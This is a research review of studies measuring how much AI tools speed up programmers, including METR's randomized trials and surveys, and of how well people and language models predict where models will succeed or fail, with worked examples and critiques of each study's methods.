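Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight would take 95 minutes each and two would take 50 minutes each. The total would fall by 14%, from 1,000 minutes to 860.

The programmer expects AI to help a lot with the last two tasks and doesn't want to do them by hand, so they submit only the other eight. METR randomly assigns each of those to be done with or without AI and finds a time saving of 5%. That is correct for the eight submitted tasks but too low for the programmer's work as a whole. Random assignment can't correct this, because the two tasks where AI would help most were never submitted. The estimate also falls if the programmers who gain most from AI refuse to join the study.

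Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose three tasks, all forecast to take 100 minutes without AI, would actually take 80, 100 and 150 minutes, an average of 110. If the programmer gives up on the longest, the average of the other two is 90. A similar task that takes 95 minutes with AI then looks about 6% slower, even though AI saved 14%. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't correct this error, because all three tasks had the same forecast.

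METR therefore considered its estimates a likely lower bound, but couldn't say how far below the true values they were. Separately, programmers found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

### Whether the forecasts for single tasks were any good

Programmers choose which tasks to hold back based on how much time they expect AI to save. This lowers the estimated speedup only if they can tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial, their predictions were badly wrong on average. If the predictions had also been unrelated to the actual savings, the missing tasks would have been much like the others, and the estimate would have been about right.

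In the first trial, the programmers seem to have had a rough idea of where AI would help most, even though they thought it would help everywhere. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the programmers expected AI to save. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

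The second trial's data point weakly in the same direction. In a blog reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved programmers 6% of their time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD tried other cut-offs before choosing one hour, looking for one that produced a large difference, and gave no margin of error, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be luck.

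If the gap is real, the missing tasks lowered METR's estimate, though perhaps not by much. If half of all tasks were missing and AI would have saved 12% of the time on each, the overall time saving would be about 9% instead of 6%. TFD also tried assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, including that the missing programmers were like the programmer who gained most, and got a saving of 20%.

Even that could be too low, because the programmers may have held back tasks unlike any they submitted. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. If he was right about those times, AI would save 90% of the time on such tasks, and reanalyzing the submitted tasks could not reveal that saving.

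### Self-reports and measurements later in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*). At that speed, a 100-minute task would take 33 minutes, compared with 82 or 96 minutes in the second trial.

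The respondents weren't necessarily wrong by that much. They were different people from the trial's participants and had somewhat newer tools, and the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. They may also have been thinking of work they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but that doesn't save nine hours if the researcher wouldn't have built the chart without AI. METR had made this argument in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), which separated the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

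When asked about the value of their work instead, the same people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR still suspected exaggeration. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR thought this was probably because they knew about the first trial and had lowered their estimates, but they may have lowered them too far or had work that suited AI less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey may not represent technical workers in general.

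In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was examining the company's data, considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them. It found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

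The 12 and the 1.9 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the staff's error. Employees could write code much faster while the company still waited for experiments to run. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

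*Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a later analysis of the first trial, argues that the original comparison may never be repeated with current tools because AI is now so widely used in programming. METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster.

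People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. But this was a pilot with only one task, and it didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI, because everyone had a model.

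## How people infer what a model can do from what they have seen

The programmers METR studied had used AI tools for dozens of hours and still misjudged how much time the tools saved. Most people have far less evidence. They ask a chatbot a few questions, see what it gets right, and decide what else to use it for. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing one answer changes what people expect of the next.

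The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. This report treats those participants as non-developers, although some were probably programmers. The researchers analysed them as a single group, so the study can't show whether programmers predict better than other people.

Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. If x is the question to predict, x′ is the other question and f is the model, the revised belief is b(x | x′, f). Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function, because it describes how people generalize from an answer they have seen to one they haven't. The change in belief is the revised belief minus the first one:

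Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Someone who first says 60% and then 75% has a change of +15 percentage points.

The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and used those more often.

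A participant who thought the two abilities were related might still leave an estimate unchanged, because someone already 95% sure of the answer could become only slightly surer. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

When people changed their estimates, they did so in fairly regular ways. By the small model's estimates, a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. Failing a chemistry question was likely to affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, while answering a question about a television sitcom had no effect on beliefs about arithmetic. Getting an easy question right did little to raise people's expectations of a model on hard ones, but getting it wrong lowered them more.

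### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Model B can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that A can only do arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that B can do all of mathematics.

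Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. They give A only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. They give B all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. On a test of all 300 questions, B would score 200 and A would score 100, but a third of the answers this user gets from B are wrong.

Whether the user is worse off with B depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs c dollars, A earns $100 and B earns 200 − 100c dollars. B is the better choice at 50 cents per mistake, where it earns $150, but it loses $700 at $9 per mistake.

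If a correct answer is worth $1 and a mistake costs $c, a user who knew the model's chance of success, p, would ask it a question only if the expected gain, p − c(1 − p), was above zero, which means p > c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if a mistake costs $1, 90% if it costs $9 and 99% if it costs $99. The researchers scored eight models at several of these thresholds. Each question a model gets right adds b to its score, where b is the probability the user gave it of succeeding, and each question it gets wrong adds c(1 − b). The total is divided by the highest possible total to give a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that people's expectations fit the model better. The table shows five of the models, with their size in billions of parameters where the developer published it.

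| Model | Mistake costs $1 (50% threshold) | Mistake costs $9 (90%) | Mistake costs $99 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and worst when they were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. One likely reason is that someone who sees one answer from GPT-4 usually sees a correct one, and then trusts the model on questions it gets wrong.

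The table does show the reversal, but it is very small. Every model scored about 0.38 at the 99% threshold. Nearly all of that score comes from questions the model got wrong, so people would have given those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only about one percentage point. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions and used their small model's estimates of what people would believe, so a gap this size could easily be chance.

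The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes each model makes. If GPT-4 gets 20% of questions wrong, a weaker model gets 60% wrong, and a user trusts both equally, the weaker model will mislead the user three times as often. The data show that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than those of much weaker models, but not that people would have been better off with Alpaca.

Some of those mistakes would have surprised almost anyone. The larger Llama-2 solved an economics problem about how much of their income people spend, but failed at basic arithmetic. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match, but got a nearly identical one wrong.

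### Whether models fail where people expect

People usually expect a model to have trouble with the same questions they do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this expectation on 32 models from three families, including versions of GPT-4. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and reorganising information. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on survey respondents' estimates of how often an average person would fail it.

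People expected models to make more errors on questions that people find harder, and this was broadly right. But models also got easy questions wrong. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the same sum is written with a plus sign.

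Users can't easily make up for this by checking. Older models often gave no real answer, which made the failure obvious, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a second survey, people frequently accepted wrong answers as right. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the model and the person checking it rarely made errors.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found an even weaker link between how hard problems are for people and how hard they are for AI. The researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

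The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But their predictions ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems, roughly 8 points too high, to 65% on the hardest, roughly 17 points too low. Predicting 82% for every problem would have been more accurate.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different questions. Zhou's ranged from tiny sums to 100-digit ones, and over such a wide range almost anything that makes a question harder for people also makes it harder for a model. School mathematics covers a narrower range. A user choosing between two fairly similar tasks is closer to the school mathematics case, where difficulty for people did not help predict how a model would do.

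Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of judging AI by human standards "human projection", and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

Here λ is 0 for someone who ignores how hard a problem is for humans and 1 for someone who relies on it completely. Participants also used human difficulty when updating their expectations of ChatGPT. They lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This is sensible when judging people, since a student who can't subtract probably can't do algebra. But if a model has the same error rate at every level of difficulty, failing an easy problem should lower expectations no more than failing a hard one.

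People project human choices onto AI, as well as human difficulty. In the experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

Judging a chatbot by a few errors can also put people off a useful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some wrong answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot that is usually accurate. The answers were all equally useless, but some were less like what a person would say. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one or, more strangely, about baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of error, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

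### A newer test with a different result

These studies used models that are now at least two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are. The way people reason from the errors they see may change more slowly than the error rates, and researchers have continued to test it.

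In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

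The researchers expected mistakes on simple diagrams to do more harm, as the idea of projection implies. People who had seen such mistakes bid an average of 23 cents and the others 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). This may be because participants saw all ten attempts in order of difficulty, which made it easy to learn where the tool failed. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, showed each person only one result before asking again what they expected of ChatGPT. In the diagram experiment, easy mistakes did seem to lower people's opinion of AI in general slightly more, so this newer experiment doesn't rule out projection altogether.

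Participants bid less when the tool had made more errors, but the difference was smaller than it should have been. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, those bids imply success rates of 54% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded 90% and 50% of the time. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves more than the tool. Even so, a 40-point difference in the tool's record changed the implied success rate by only 12 points.

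People may also learn less from an AI's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when people thought it came from a human.

### Carlini's forecasting game

In August 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, an online game in which players estimate the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, solved each of 28 tasks. The tasks include naming the capital of France, finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and drawing the word "hello" out of text characters.

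The game uses log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the visitor gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A visitor who gives GPT-4 a 50% chance of success loses 0.69 whatever the outcome. A visitor who gives it a 90% chance loses 0.11 if it succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. The largest loss on a results page is 6.9, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance.

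Carlini's results pages compare each player's losses with other visitors' averages. A player who left every answer at 50% would lose 0.69 per task. The average visitor lost more than that on 26 of the 28 tasks, all except the capital of France and an integration problem. The average loss across all the tasks was about 1.40, roughly twice the loss from leaving every answer at 50%.

This is clear evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster can't average more than 0.69 over many questions, but it doesn't show that visitors knew nothing about GPT-4. Someone who is always completely certain and is right 80% of the time would have an average loss of about 1.38, since each miss adds 6.9 to the total. If the same person said 80% every time, the average loss would fall to 0.50 with no better knowledge of the model. The Brier score penalizes certainty less severely. It would give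 the always-certain person 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Visitors to the game found a computer scientist's website and chose to play, so they don't represent any population and were probably more interested in AI than most people. Some may have typed numbers carelessly or played again after learning the answers, and the averages don't separate programmers from anyone else. The tasks also aren't a fair sample of what people ask GPT-4. Carlini invites readers to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, and if the existing ones were chosen for the same reason, someone with sensible expectations about ordinary tasks would still look overconfident.

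### Programmers and heavy users

A direct comparison would give programmers and other people the same tasks and check their predictions against a model's answers. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes part of such a test, in which users would estimate how often a model will write acceptable code for different prompts. The prompts would vary in length and complexity to show whether users expect the model to be equally reliable on all of them. The study didn't run this test, and the other evidence is indirect.

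People who use AI more also think better of it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that most non-users in its survey had a negative opinion of what generative AI can do, while users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and some of them may have stopped using AI because they found it useless. A favourable opinion also isn't necessarily accurate.

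Heavy users also see different answers than casual users do. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) compares skilled and novice users' conversations with AI. Skilled users brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with about 1.5 for novices. At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of skilled users' conversations, a higher share than for novices. Novices tended to accept whatever they got, so they may also have missed some failures. A programmer and a casual user could therefore reason equally well and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

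Technical experience doesn't prevent basic mistakes about what a chatbot can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who programmed with chatbots and seemed to expect them to browse the web or run code when the chatbots couldn't. Knowing about AI may also make people worse at judging their own work with it. WBUR (2026) reported on a study where people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

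Users unfamiliar with AI may rely more on human standards when judging what it can do. In a follow-up analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that mistakes on simple diagrams may have mattered more to people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. They hadn't planned this comparison, so another experiment is needed to confirm the result.

### Asking the model itself

A user who can't tell whether a model will succeed might ask it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its probability of solving each task, then attempted it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher probabilities to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed, so the estimates contained some information. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at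 telling the two apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

The researchers then offered models nine contracts, one after another, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. If a model estimated its chance of success at 80% each time, every contract would have an expected profit of 60 cents by that estimate, and the model would accept them all.

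Some models improved after seeing their earlier failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious rather than better at predicting which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. On longer programming tasks, several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked.

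People seem better than language models at judging how well they have done, at least on short tasks with clear answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at trivia, sports forecasts and a picture-guessing game. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates afterwards.

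Experts in a subject may be better than a model at judging which questions it can answer. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right more often on questions that experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings were poor predictors of their accuracy. These experts counted as non-developers, and their knowledge of the subject seems to have helped them make these judgments.

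Even an expert can't safely assume that a model is reliable across a whole subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset. For example, a model that accurately predicted one fact about a group of people often couldn't do the same for another.

### What helps people predict better

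Making a model seem less human can help people judge what it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people practise assigning mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, with feedback after each of 60 choices. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With ten problems of each kind, the best plan was to give people the easy ones and the AI the hard ones, for about 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

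Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, as chatbots do, while the other half saw a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the second. The best plan was chosen by 55% of the first group and 73% of the second. Both groups had seen plenty of results, so the humanlike presentation seems to have made it harder to learn from them. It is not yet known whether a plainer presentation would help with a chatbot that people use every day and already think of as humanlike.

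Another approach is to teach people where a model fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would use AI for each of 20 exam questions, then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again. Eighteen got better at predicting where the model would fail. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it.

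The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and there was no comparison group that went without it, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the questions twice. But the descriptions mentioned most of the topics on which accuracy improved, which suggests that the teaching helped. On questions about global facts, accuracy rose from 13% to 87%.

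Teaching also lowered accuracy on some subjects, from 50% to 8% on machine-learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An earlier study using the same lessons found no improvement in how many questions people and the model got right together. The two results are compatible, because knowing that a model will fail doesn't help someone who can't answer the question either.

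Lessons like these also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. Users of the newer model have less to memorise, but it would help them anticipate a smaller share of the model's errors.
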